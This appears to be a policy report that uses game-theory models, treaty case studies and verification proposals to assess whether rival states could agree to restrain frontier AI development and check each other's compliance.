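Let d be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with the present one. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 now. An impatient government has a low d, and so does one that expects to lose office soon. Let L be the number of rounds a state can cheat before its rival finds out.

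A state that keeps the agreement gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. A cheat gets T for L rounds and P in every later round, which is worth [T − d^L(T − P)]/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The left side is the weight the government gives today to the round in which its rival finds out. On the right, T − R is what a government that cheats gains in each round before discovery, and T − P is how far its payoff drops afterwards. With the payoffs above, the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. If the rival finds out after one round and d is exactly 0.5, keeping the agreement and cheating are both worth 6, so a more patient government would keep the agreement.

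Slower discovery and a larger prize both make restraint harder. Raising T to 20 represents a case in which cheating could win a decisive lead:

| Payoff from cheating | Lowest d if discovery takes 1 round | Lowest d if discovery takes 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| T = 5 | 0.5 | about 0.84 |
| T = 20 | about 0.89 | about 0.97 |

A government that values next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's would keep the agreement at T = 5 even if its rival took six years to discover cheating. At T = 20, it would cheat unless its rival would find out within about a year. An arrangement that works for ordinary military technology could therefore fail for AI, even with equally good inspectors, if governments believe a short lead would be decisive.

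The threat to race forever is also not fully credible. Once a state has caught its rival cheating, both would do better to return to restraint, which gives each 3, than to keep racing, which gives each 1. If both expect this, the punishment will be short. Suppose cheating is discovered after one round and both sides resume restraint after a fixed number of rounds of racing. At T = 5, one round of punishment would not deter any government, while two rounds are enough if d is at least 0.62. At T = 20, even eight rounds would not deter the most patient government.

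*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024), an overview of this research, also accounts for the chance that cheating is never discovered. If monitoring is poor or punishment is brief, the parties may have to promise less to keep their promises credible. Even when all the conditions hold, restraint is only one possible outcome, because a state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing.

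### Ten states

When many states are involved, the problem is getting them to join in the first place. Suppose ten states face a common danger from AI accidents. Each state that holds back gives up 1 unit of benefit and provides 0.3 units to every state, including itself. A state that holds back alone ends up 0.7 units worse off, so no state does it. If all ten hold back, each gains 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2 units.

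Willing states could form a coalition whose members hold back only if doing so benefits them as a group. With three members, each would gain 0.9 but give up 1, so they would not hold back. The coalition needs at least four members.

| Coalition members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (nobody holds back) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
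| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 | no outsiders | 2.7 |

Only the coalition of four is stable. If one member left, the other three would abandon their restraint, and the state that left would lose its payoff of 0.2. A fifth state would not join, because its payoff would fall from 1.2 to 0.5. In any larger coalition, a member could leave and still benefit from the others' restraint. The six outsiders get 1.2 each, while the four members get 0.2 each. The ten states get 8 in total, compared with 20 if all of them took part.

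Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similar conclusion with two more elaborate models. In both models, agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. One of them allows only agreements that the parties would not want to renegotiate after a breach.

Harstad shows that if the cost of effort rises steeply, a stable coalition has at most three members, however serious the shared harm. Yet nearly every country has joined the Paris climate agreement, possibly because broad agreements require less of their members. In Harstad's model, a coalition can have up to 1 + 2/w members, where w is the weight that members give to each other's interests when they decide how much to do. The limit is three members if w is 1 and nine if w is a quarter. Each of the nine does as much as each of the three would, because its contribution helps more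 fellow members. A modest agreement can therefore achieve more in total than an ambitious one that few states join.

A government may also stay in an agreement because it fears that its departure would lead others to leave. The coalition of four holds together for this reason, and much larger groups can hold together in models where governments look several steps ahead.

Experiments also give some reason to doubt the theory's bleakest results. In the ten-state model, raising the benefit from 0.3 to 0.4 shrinks the stable coalition from four to three, because fewer members are enough to make restraint worthwhile. But in *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty*, Burger and Kolstad (2009) found experimentally that coalitions grew when the benefits were higher. People in an experiment don't answer to voters or generals, but the result suggests real coalitions may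 respond to a growing danger better than the theory predicts.

### What a club can offer

An agreement can attract more states by offering a club benefit, which only members receive. In the ten-state model, a state that joins a coalition of four or more gives up 1 and gets back 0.3 from its own restraint, a net loss of 0.7. A club benefit of at least 0.7 therefore makes every state willing to join, whatever the others do. A penalty of 0.7 on every outsider would have the same effect.

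*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes trade penalties on states that stay out of a climate agreement. Using economic theory and an empirical model, it finds that without sanctions on outsiders, the only stable coalitions are those that cut emissions very little, but that small trade penalties can sustain a large coalition.

This is easier in the model than in practice because the model's members lose nothing by providing the club benefit. In practice, a country that restricts trade with outsiders also hurts its own companies. A club's benefits may also depend on its size. If each existing member added only 0.1 to a newcomer's benefit, for instance through access to its market, outsiders would start joining only once the club had seven members. The founders would have to bring in several states at once or pay the early ones to join.

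For AI, the obvious club benefits are advanced chips and access to leading models, which many middle powers want and cannot make for themselves. But the United States and its partners already control most of the chip supply, so a club can offer Washington few benefits of this kind. China wants the chips, but they would let it train larger models if it later broke the agreement, so supplying them would raise T, its payoff from defecting.

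The benefit must also depend on the state accepting limits on what it builds. If a state can get chips in return for investment or military help instead, as the United Arab Emirates did, the offer of chips gives it no added reason to accept those limits.

### Do states keep promises because the promises are easy?

Some legal scholars think models of cheating and punishment misdescribe most treaties. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that states seldom violate treaties deliberately. They trace most apparent breaches to ambiguous wording, to governments that lack the means to do what they promised, and to the time social and economic changes take. They recommend clearer rules, technical help, better dispute settlement and more openness about what each party is doing. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use.

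States may also have reasons to comply without being threatened. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and officials follow established rules by default because reconsidering every obligation takes time. A treaty can also change how other states see the same act. Without the 1972 treaty on missile defences, the United States would have answered a Soviet defence system with a limited military or political move. With the treaty in force, building that system would have been a breach and would have damaged relations in every area. In the two-rival model, a binding promise can therefore lower the payoff from cheating.

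Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that nobody can measure the general level of compliance, and present states' tendency to comply as a useful working assumption. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but dispute what it means. They compare states to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. States likewise avoid making treaties they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore show only that most treaties demand little.

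Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In one tariff model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. The threat of a two-period trade war is enough to sustain a 5% cut. The threat of a permanent trade war sustains a cut of about 37%, the deepest that any threat in the model can sustain.

As evidence, they cite SALT II, a 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union whose limits still left room for 50–70% more nuclear weapons. They also cite the 1922 Washington naval treaty among the main sea powers, which demanded much more and was violated many times. Two American aircraft carriers each weighed about 36,000 tons despite a limit of 33,000, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. Neither ambiguous rules nor an inability to comply explains these violations.

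One counterexample is the American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, signed in 1987, which eliminated a whole class of weapons and had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was near its end, so nobody knows what it would have built without the treaty.

Both sides are partly right about AI because governments have made different kinds of promise. The understanding between the United States and China on human involvement in military decisions is so loosely worded that each could accuse the other in good faith of breaking it, so consultation would help more than sanctions. States could follow most of the A Coruña recommendations without giving up anything important, so good compliance would be little evidence of their willingness to accept limits. A cap on training frontier models would be much harder to keep, so the case for enforcing it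 is stronger.

### Models of an AI race

Recent models of AI races also include a danger that threatens every competitor. Competitors may then prefer restraint even without the threat of punishment, because winning an unsafe race may be worse for them than not racing.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a single decision by two states to pause or race towards superintelligence. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which would harm both states. The outcome depends on how bad the governments think this would be compared with the value of winning safely. For two evenly matched states that are fairly sure what superintelligence requires, and a race in which the winner takes everything, their formulas give these results:

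| Harm from losing control, compared with the value of a safe win | Outcome |
|---|---|
| less than about 1.6 times as large | both race |
| about 1.6 to 8.9 times | both pause if they trust each other, otherwise both race |
| more than about 8.9 times | both pause, whatever they expect of each other |

In the middle range, each state would rather pause if the other does, so they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. The obstacle is fear of being the only one to pause. If the loser still received 30% of the winner's benefits, the thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Credible promises to share the gains from AI could therefore help bring about a pause as much as warnings about the danger.

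In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can change their speed of development at any time. The risk of disaster depends on how far the most capable system has moved ahead of safety research, which advances at a fixed rate. A disaster ends both companies' profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the companies can slow to the pace of safety research without a government forcing them. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder when companies can hide their newest systems for a while, because a company that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

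*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to describing an agreement between Washington and Beijing. A leader and a follower six months behind it both pause work on more capable AI and pay for monitoring. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower catches up. At the start of the pause, catching up would take the follower 12 months. But both countries keep adding chips, so after two years of full compliance, a secret programme could catch up in under six months, even though the visible gap has not changed.

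Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, and its burden on each country must be smaller than the country's gain from the agreement. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter cheating, because (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) is 0.32. The same ratio appears in the two-rival model, where it is the weight on the future needed to deter cheating rather than the chance of discovery.

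Deterrence on these terms is fragile, since an attempt to cheat would still succeed 68% of the time. Keeping up even a 32% chance requires more intensive monitoring as the time to respond shrinks, and eventually neither country will pay for it:

| Situation | Agreement can hold until |
|---|---|
| Main example | month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | it cannot start |
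| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | month 10.9 |
| Both countries also commit to equal, verified safety research | month 25.5 |

Gan chose illustrative values for the national payoffs and monitoring costs, so these dates are not forecasts. The more reliable lesson is that monitoring needs to improve every year if an agreement allows computing power to keep growing.

### Where the assumptions fail

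Real rivals are seldom equal. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a clear lead makes it easier for the leader to pause alone but harder to get the follower to join, because racing is the follower's best chance to overtake. Gan finds that similar computing power can also prevent an agreement. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months, and an agreement then cannot start at the baseline monitoring cost. Kolstad (2011) finds that larger coalitions are more likely to be stable when their members have similar resources. An AI coalition that included the United States and many states without a frontier developer would be very unequal.

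A state also contains many decision-makers, and one of its AI companies could break a limit without the government's knowledge. If the other side responded by racing permanently, it would end an agreement that neither government had meant to break. Asking for an explanation first, as Chayes and Chayes recommend, would be wiser, although a government could use the delay to shield a company that was acting on its orders.

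Companies may also want restraint for their own reasons. Fudenberg and Koh note that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slowing frontier development so safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, companies count only their own lost profits. A government that also counted harm to the public would want restraint at lower levels of risk, so voluntary restraint by companies may come too late.

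Elections can also make a state less likely to keep a commitment. A president with two years left in office may give little weight to a punishment that will fall on a successor, which lowers d. A new government may not value its predecessor's promises at all, as the American reversal on the REAIM texts suggests.

Governments do not know how dangerous advanced AI will be, and they may disagree about it. Suppose one of two evenly matched governments thinks losing control would be ten times as bad as a safe win is good, and the other thinks it would be about as bad as a safe win is good. By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the first government pauses and the second races. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration and the creation of AI safety institutes. Most of that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and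 later summit declarations put less emphasis on catastrophic risk, so the trend is less clear than they suggest.

Greater danger does not always make an agreement easier to keep, because the threat to resume racing deters cheating only if a state would carry it out. Gan tests a scenario in which an open race begun at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leading state would then rather stay paused than respond to cheating by racing, so the threat does not deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, the risk from a race has fallen enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement can hold from then until about month 10.

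The most serious problem for the two-rival model is that one state may win the race permanently, whereas the model assumes that a state that cheats eventually falls back to P. If a few months of secret work gave a state a permanent lead, it would get T forever, and no amount of patience would make restraint the better choice. To prevent this, the other state would have to discover the work before the breakthrough. For this reason, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines safeguards built into AI chips, judges possible agreements by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning.

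It is unclear whether a short lead would be decisive. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause overtakes the waiting leader after a year. But the follower can then no longer learn from the leader's more advanced work, and its own research is much slower. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

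## Which international commitments have held, and which have not?

Trade and finance treaties have the best record of achieving what their members intended. The record elsewhere is much weaker, though there are a few clear successes, such as the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. The evidence comes from statistical studies of many treaties and histories of individual ones.

### What 224 studies found

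In 2022, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the broadest study so far of the effects of treaties, by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. Over ten years, they searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 relevant studies, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They covered only treaties among more than two countries. They could combine the results of 82 of the studies in a meta-analysis, which estimates an average effect from many separate results.

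Studies can measure effects in different units, such as dollars for trade and tonnes for pollution, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If a treaty appears to raise trade by 10% and the standard error is 5%, the Z-statistic is 2. Results at least that far from zero are unlikely to be due to chance.

Only trade and finance treaties showed measurable progress towards their aims. The team found no such effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some treaties may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to increases in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards and then face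 few consequences for ignoring them.

Outside trade and finance, an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed likely to help. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated in smaller groups also seemed to do somewhat better, as one would expect from the trade-off between breadth and depth.

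Reciprocity may explain why trade treaties do well. If one country breaches an agreement by raising its tariffs, the country it hurts can bring a claim and eventually withdraw its own concessions. Governments have no comparable interest in how another state treats its own citizens, according to *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*.

An important limit of the meta-analysis is that a Z-statistic depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. A study of 100,000 trade flows can produce a high Z-statistic from a small effect, while a study of 40 arms control decisions can fail to detect a large one. Trade treaties may therefore appear more effective partly because their data are better. An average can also hide a success like the Montreal Protocol among many weaker environmental treaties.

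The data on human rights are particularly doubtful. According to *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties*, monitors' standards for reporting abuses have changed over time, which biases the measurements. If monitors look harder for abuses each year, a country's conduct can appear unchanged even when it is improving.

The finding on enforcement is also less certain than it sounds, because governments choose which treaties include enforcement clauses. They may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* set out in advance the plan to compare enforcement mechanisms, which reduces the risk that the finding is a chance pattern but does not rule out this explanation.

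### Would members have done it anyway?

States choose whether to join a treaty, which complicates studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and of other treaties too. Researchers call this the selection problem. The best-known dispute about it concerns Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Countries that accept this article promise not to restrict ordinary international payments, such as a company's payment for imported machinery.

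Beth Simmons, a political scientist, found in 2000 that countries bound by Article VIII were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions than comparable countries that were not. Von Stein (2005) objected in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that the IMF usually encourages countries to sign only after they have reduced their restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, beginning about four years before they signed. Comparing signatories with other countries therefore can't by itself show how much of the difference was caused by signing.

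Von Stein modelled a country's decision to sign together with its later behaviour, to account for unmeasured factors, such as a government's commitment to open markets, that could make a country both more likely to sign and less likely to restrict payments. After this correction, signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country had lifted them, and had almost no effect from the second year.

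In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied to von Stein that a treaty can select willing states and still constrain them later. A government that expects a breach to damage its reputation has reason to bring its policies into line before signing, so early compliance may be an effect of the treaty. In their replication, correcting for unmeasured factors reduced the first-year effect only from about 14 points to 10. They showed that most of the gap between the two estimates came from other choices in von Stein's model, especially its treatment of time.

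Simmons and Hopkins then compared signatories with non-signatories that had similar records of restrictions, openness to foreign capital and other characteristics. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, with an uncertainty range of about 4 to 43 points. This method can't account for unmeasured differences between the two groups. It also left out about a third of the 66 signatories because they had no close match, and these may have been the countries most determined to sign.

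Both sides found some effect, so Article VIII probably did more than record what governments already intended to do. But simply comparing members with non-members is likely to overstate a treaty's effect. The same caution applies to the EU's compliance with the Council of Europe's AI convention, because the EU had already passed its AI Act.

### Four treaties

Individual treaties can show why a commitment held or failed, which an average cannot. Four treaties on weapons and the environment differ widely in their membership and in how members could detect or punish a breach:

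| | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Landmine treaty, 1997 | New START, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joined | every UN member by 2009 | more than 185 states | more than 160 states, but not the US, Russia or China | the US and Russia |
| Detection | national reports, air samples | no inspections | national reports, outside researchers | inspections, data exchanges, satellites |
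| Penalty for a breach | possible loss of trade and funding | complaint to the Security Council, where a veto applies | none in practice | the other side can respond in kind |
| Benefit to members | trade, money for poorer members | rivals' restraint, scientific cooperation | help with clearing mines | knowledge of the rival's forces |
| Change in threat | evidence of the danger grew | Cold War rivalry continued | Russia invaded Ukraine | relations collapsed over Ukraine |
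| Result | held, with some breaches | the Soviet Union cheated on a vast scale | five states left, most stayed | limits largely held, inspections ended, treaty expired |

### The Montreal Protocol

Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty began with 46 countries, including all the major producers, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

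As Dugoua (2021) describes, members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members and threatened to ban products made with them. Without these restrictions, a company could have moved its CFC factory to a country outside the treaty and sold the output back to members. The restrictions also meant that each new member shrank the market open to outsiders, so staying out became more costly as the treaty grew.

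The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries easier terms. They had ten more years to meet the main targets, and in 1990 members agreed to set up a fund to help them pay the costs of complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for such help. The protocol therefore offered a real benefit reserved for members.

CFC production and use fell by more than 80% within a decade, according to Dugoua. Eos' *Setting the Stage for Climate Action Under the Montreal Protocol* puts the eventual reduction in ozone-depleting substances at more than 99%.

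Members also corrected breaches. In the mid-1990s, Russia admitted that it could not meet its deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted its CFC exports while donors paid to close its factories, which stopped production by the end of 2000. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Air samples from South Korea and Japan helped researchers trace much of the increase to eastern China. The government tightened enforcement, and emissions soon fell.

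Some economists think the Montreal Protocol succeeded because it was easy to keep. In the 1980s, the US government estimated that the benefits of cutting CFCs, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would far exceed the costs. Dugoua found that scientific articles and patents on 14 possible substitutes increased sharply after the agreement, which challenges another common explanation, that companies already had substitutes. The treaty therefore seems to have made compliance cheaper, though complying was still easier for governments than giving up a weapon would be.

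### The Biological Weapons Convention

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it from the start. It hid much of its weapons work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and the wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak but could not prove it, and independent scientists established the source only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

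Western governments learned how large the programme was when one of its senior scientists defected to Britain in 1989, more than 14 years after the convention entered into force. In the two-rival example with the smaller prize for cheating, detection has to come within about six years to deter a violation, so detection was probably far too slow to deter the Soviet Union.

The Soviet Union also faced little punishment after the programme was discovered. Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, whose reforms they wanted to support and whose cooperation they wanted to keep. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, but plans for Russia, Britain and the United States to visit each other's laboratories broke down within a few years.

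The American record on biological weapons illustrates the selection problem. President Richard Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers considered them less useful than nuclear weapons. The United States had already decided to give them up when it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, so its compliance is weak evidence that the convention restrained it.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated for years over a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would probably miss a hidden programme and might expose the secrets of drug companies and legitimate defence laboratories. The objection had some merit, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. Supporters replied that even imperfect inspections would make cheating riskier.

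### The landmine treaty

The landmine treaty bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it in Ottawa, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Russia, China and the United States never joined. The members have no permanent inspection body and have never imposed sanctions for a breach, but they have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

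This record is better than would be expected from the theory of self-enforcing agreements. This may be partly because most members did not expect to need these mines. Armies that faced a likely invasion had a stronger reason to keep them, and Finland joined only in 2012.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026. The Swedish Defence Research Agency's *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* attributes Finland's decision above all to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics after the fighting in Ukraine. It also cites political changes in the United States and Finland, and Finland's population and economy.

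Russia never joined the treaty, so its absence alone does not explain why the five states left. They accepted one-sided restraint while an invasion seemed unlikely and reconsidered when it seemed more likely. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in, so a government's judgement matters as well as its location.

The five states left through the treaty's own procedure, which requires six months' notice. Ukraine could not do the same, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. It announced instead that it had "suspended" the treaty, which Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow, according to Global Rift. The clause kept Ukraine legally in the treaty but did not make it comply, which shows the weakness of forbidding a state to leave when it most wants to.

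Finland now wants to restart domestic production of anti-personnel mines. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) puts the planned number at one million. Finnish leaders say the mines would stay in storage in peacetime. *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades* (Overton, 2026) warns of civilian casualties and weaker humanitarian protection. Supporters reply that mines could slow a Russian attack along a border of more than 1,300 kilometres.

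Allies that remain in the treaty face practical problems, which FOI expects to be particularly difficult for Sweden because it cooperates closely with Finland's armed forces but interprets the treaty strictly. Swedish soldiers might, for example, have to avoid helping a Finnish unit lay mines during a joint operation.

### New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each, meaning those on long-range missiles and bombers. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, and the two notified each other when they moved or changed weapons. They carried out more than 300 inspections, and both met the limits by the 2018 deadline.

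New START had no separate penalties, but each side had reason to comply. Satellites and inspections made a large build-up hard to hide, and if one side had deployed many more warheads, the other could have loaded more onto its existing missiles. The treaty was therefore close to the two-rival model of quick detection and a credible response.

The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. In August 2022, Russia refused to let them resume, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions put its own inspectors at a disadvantage. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 and blamed American support for Ukraine. He said Russia would still respect the limits on weapons. The United States responded by withholding some of its own data.

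Without inspections, the United States became less certain of what Russia was doing. Satellite images can show missile silos but cannot easily show how many warheads are on a missile. In its assessment for 2024, the State Department found no large build-up above the limits but thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year.

The United States and Russia used New START's only permitted extension in 2021. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Good inspections had helped each side trust the other's numbers, but they depended on the wider relationship between the two countries, and Russia could end them without leaving the treaty.

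### What the lasting commitments had in common

The clearest successes among the four cases are the Montreal Protocol and, for most of its duration, New START. Four cases are too few to determine how much each condition contributed, and each condition has at least one exception.

Both treaties included the states whose behaviour mattered most. The major CFC producers joined the Montreal Protocol at the beginning, and the United States and Russia held nearly all the weapons New START was meant to limit. Such membership is not always necessary, however, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty has largely held without India, Pakistan and Israel.

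Members could also discover an important breach in time to respond. The Biological Weapons Convention gave its members no reliable way to do this, and the Soviet Union took advantage of that. But the United States destroyed its biological weapons without any inspectors, so a state that no longer wants a weapon may give it up even if nobody can check.

Breaking these commitments was also likely to hurt the violator. Violators of the Montreal Protocol risked losing trade and money, and a state that built up its nuclear arsenal could expect its rival to do the same. The landmine treaty is the exception, because most members have kept it without any threat of punishment. It is a better precedent for states that have little need for a weapon than for states that expect to use it in war.

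Members of both successful treaties, the Montreal Protocol and New START, gained something they could not easily get outside them. Poorer countries received help to replace CFCs, and the United States and Russia learned details of each other's nuclear forces. Such benefits can lose their value in a crisis. Russia gave up the information from New START's inspections when it decided other aims mattered more.

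Commitments have also lasted longer when the threat to members did not grow. The landmine withdrawals are the clearest evidence. New START is a partial exception, because its weapons limits largely held through nearly four years of war in Ukraine. Each government could still match any increase by the other, so neither would have gained much by exceeding the limits.

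## Can rival states check each other's compliance with AI rules?

Rival states could already count the AI chips in each other's large, declared data centres if they let inspectors in. They cannot yet reliably tell what those chips are being used for without exposing secrets, and they would struggle to rule out smaller hidden sites. A duty to declare large sites would therefore be much easier to check than a limit on what may run there.

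### Four questions for inspectors

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), considers a government that declares its large data centres and what it uses them for. Other governments then want to know whether the declared work took place, whether it complies with the rules, whether the government also used the declared sites for work it left out, and whether it has sites it has not declared.

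A state that wants to cheat will do so where the checks are weakest. If inspectors had a 90% chance of spotting a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden site, the system would have about a 20% chance of catching a careful violator.

Compliance may depend on how a model performs in safety tests. The developer then has to show that the model it submits is the one it uses, preferably without handing over a copy. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a test in which the parties could inspect the code. Lawfare, a legal and security site, argues that such code can protect secrets better than a human inspector, because its designers can prevent it from retaining anything it does not need. But those three were cooperating willingly, and rival governments would also have to trust the hardware.

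### Why computing power is the usual handle

Most proposals for checking compliance start with chips because they are hard to make and, in large numbers, hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that frontier AI chips need. A site with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, but electricity has too many other uses to be a good measure by itself. Data and algorithms are easier to hide because they take up very little physical space.

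Software is harder to control than hardware. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), the weights of the largest downloadable models fill about one terabyte, so a copy fits on a portable drive. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that a state has deleted every copy of a banned model. Limits on using a model are also harder to check than limits on training it, because training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few chips can run the finished model.

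Checks on computing power would miss much military AI. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and software that helps a drone recognise vehicles may need far fewer chips. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions would be even harder to verify, because inspectors cannot tell from power use whether an officer thought about a strike before approving it.

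### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be used to answer all four questions. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 18 experts in fields including computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy and international relations.

| Layer | What it observes | Secrets at risk | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
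| Security features in AI chips | code and data on the chip | models and code, if the protection fails | basic versions exist but are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | data passing between chips | models and code, if the device leaks | strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | power use, heat, electromagnetic signals | few from the sensors, more from re-running the work | important technical problems unsolved |
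| Whistleblower programmes | violations that staff report | anything the staff know | could start with little preparation |
| Staff interviews | answers and inconsistencies | anything the staff know | could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | people, communications, computer systems | whatever an agency can obtain | already in use |

A chip with suitable security features could sign a record of the code and data it used. Only the result of an agreed test would leave the machine. This would be the most precise layer of verification, because the others infer a chip's activity from outside. But the chip would be hard to trust, because a rival may have designed, made or altered it. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

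A network tap copies a sample of the data passing between chips so that analysts can compare it with the declared work. Both governments would want to examine the tap's design and take some of the devices apart, in case the other side had added a way to spy or sabotage. Complete coverage would require changes to proprietary hardware close to the chips.

A power meter may show that a chip worked harder than its declared task required, but not which model it was training. Baker and colleagues would therefore combine physical sensors with re-running parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. Re-running samples gives statistical evidence, while cryptographic proofs could give stronger guarantees without relying on trusted hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies the amount of computation these proofs require as the main problem.

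Whistleblower programmes rely on the difficulty of keeping a large project secret. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. Regular private meetings with inspectors would give people on such projects a chance to report a violation. Interviews could also uncover violations that staff did not intend to disclose, and an agreed list of questions would limit what else they revealed. Whistleblower programmes and interviews may both become less effective as AI takes over more of the research and fewer people know about each project.

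Intelligence agencies can monitor other states without permission, but they may be unable to convince other countries of their findings without revealing their sources. Some treaties have protected this kind of monitoring. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, counts ten arms control clauses, all in bilateral treaties, in which states promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and similar means of observation.

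### Inspectors now or better chips later

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, place more weight on physical access. They wrote the survey at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, and it reached a wider research audience in June 2025. It covers three tasks: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not part of a large training run, and checking that the results of model tests are genuine. Drawing on earlier research and discussions with experts, Scher and Thiergart estimate how long various methods would take to prepare:

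| Method | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | under 1 year |
| Counting and identifying chips during visits | under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a site | under 2 years |
| Secure processor fitted beside existing chips | 1–2 years to develop, about 1 more to produce and install |
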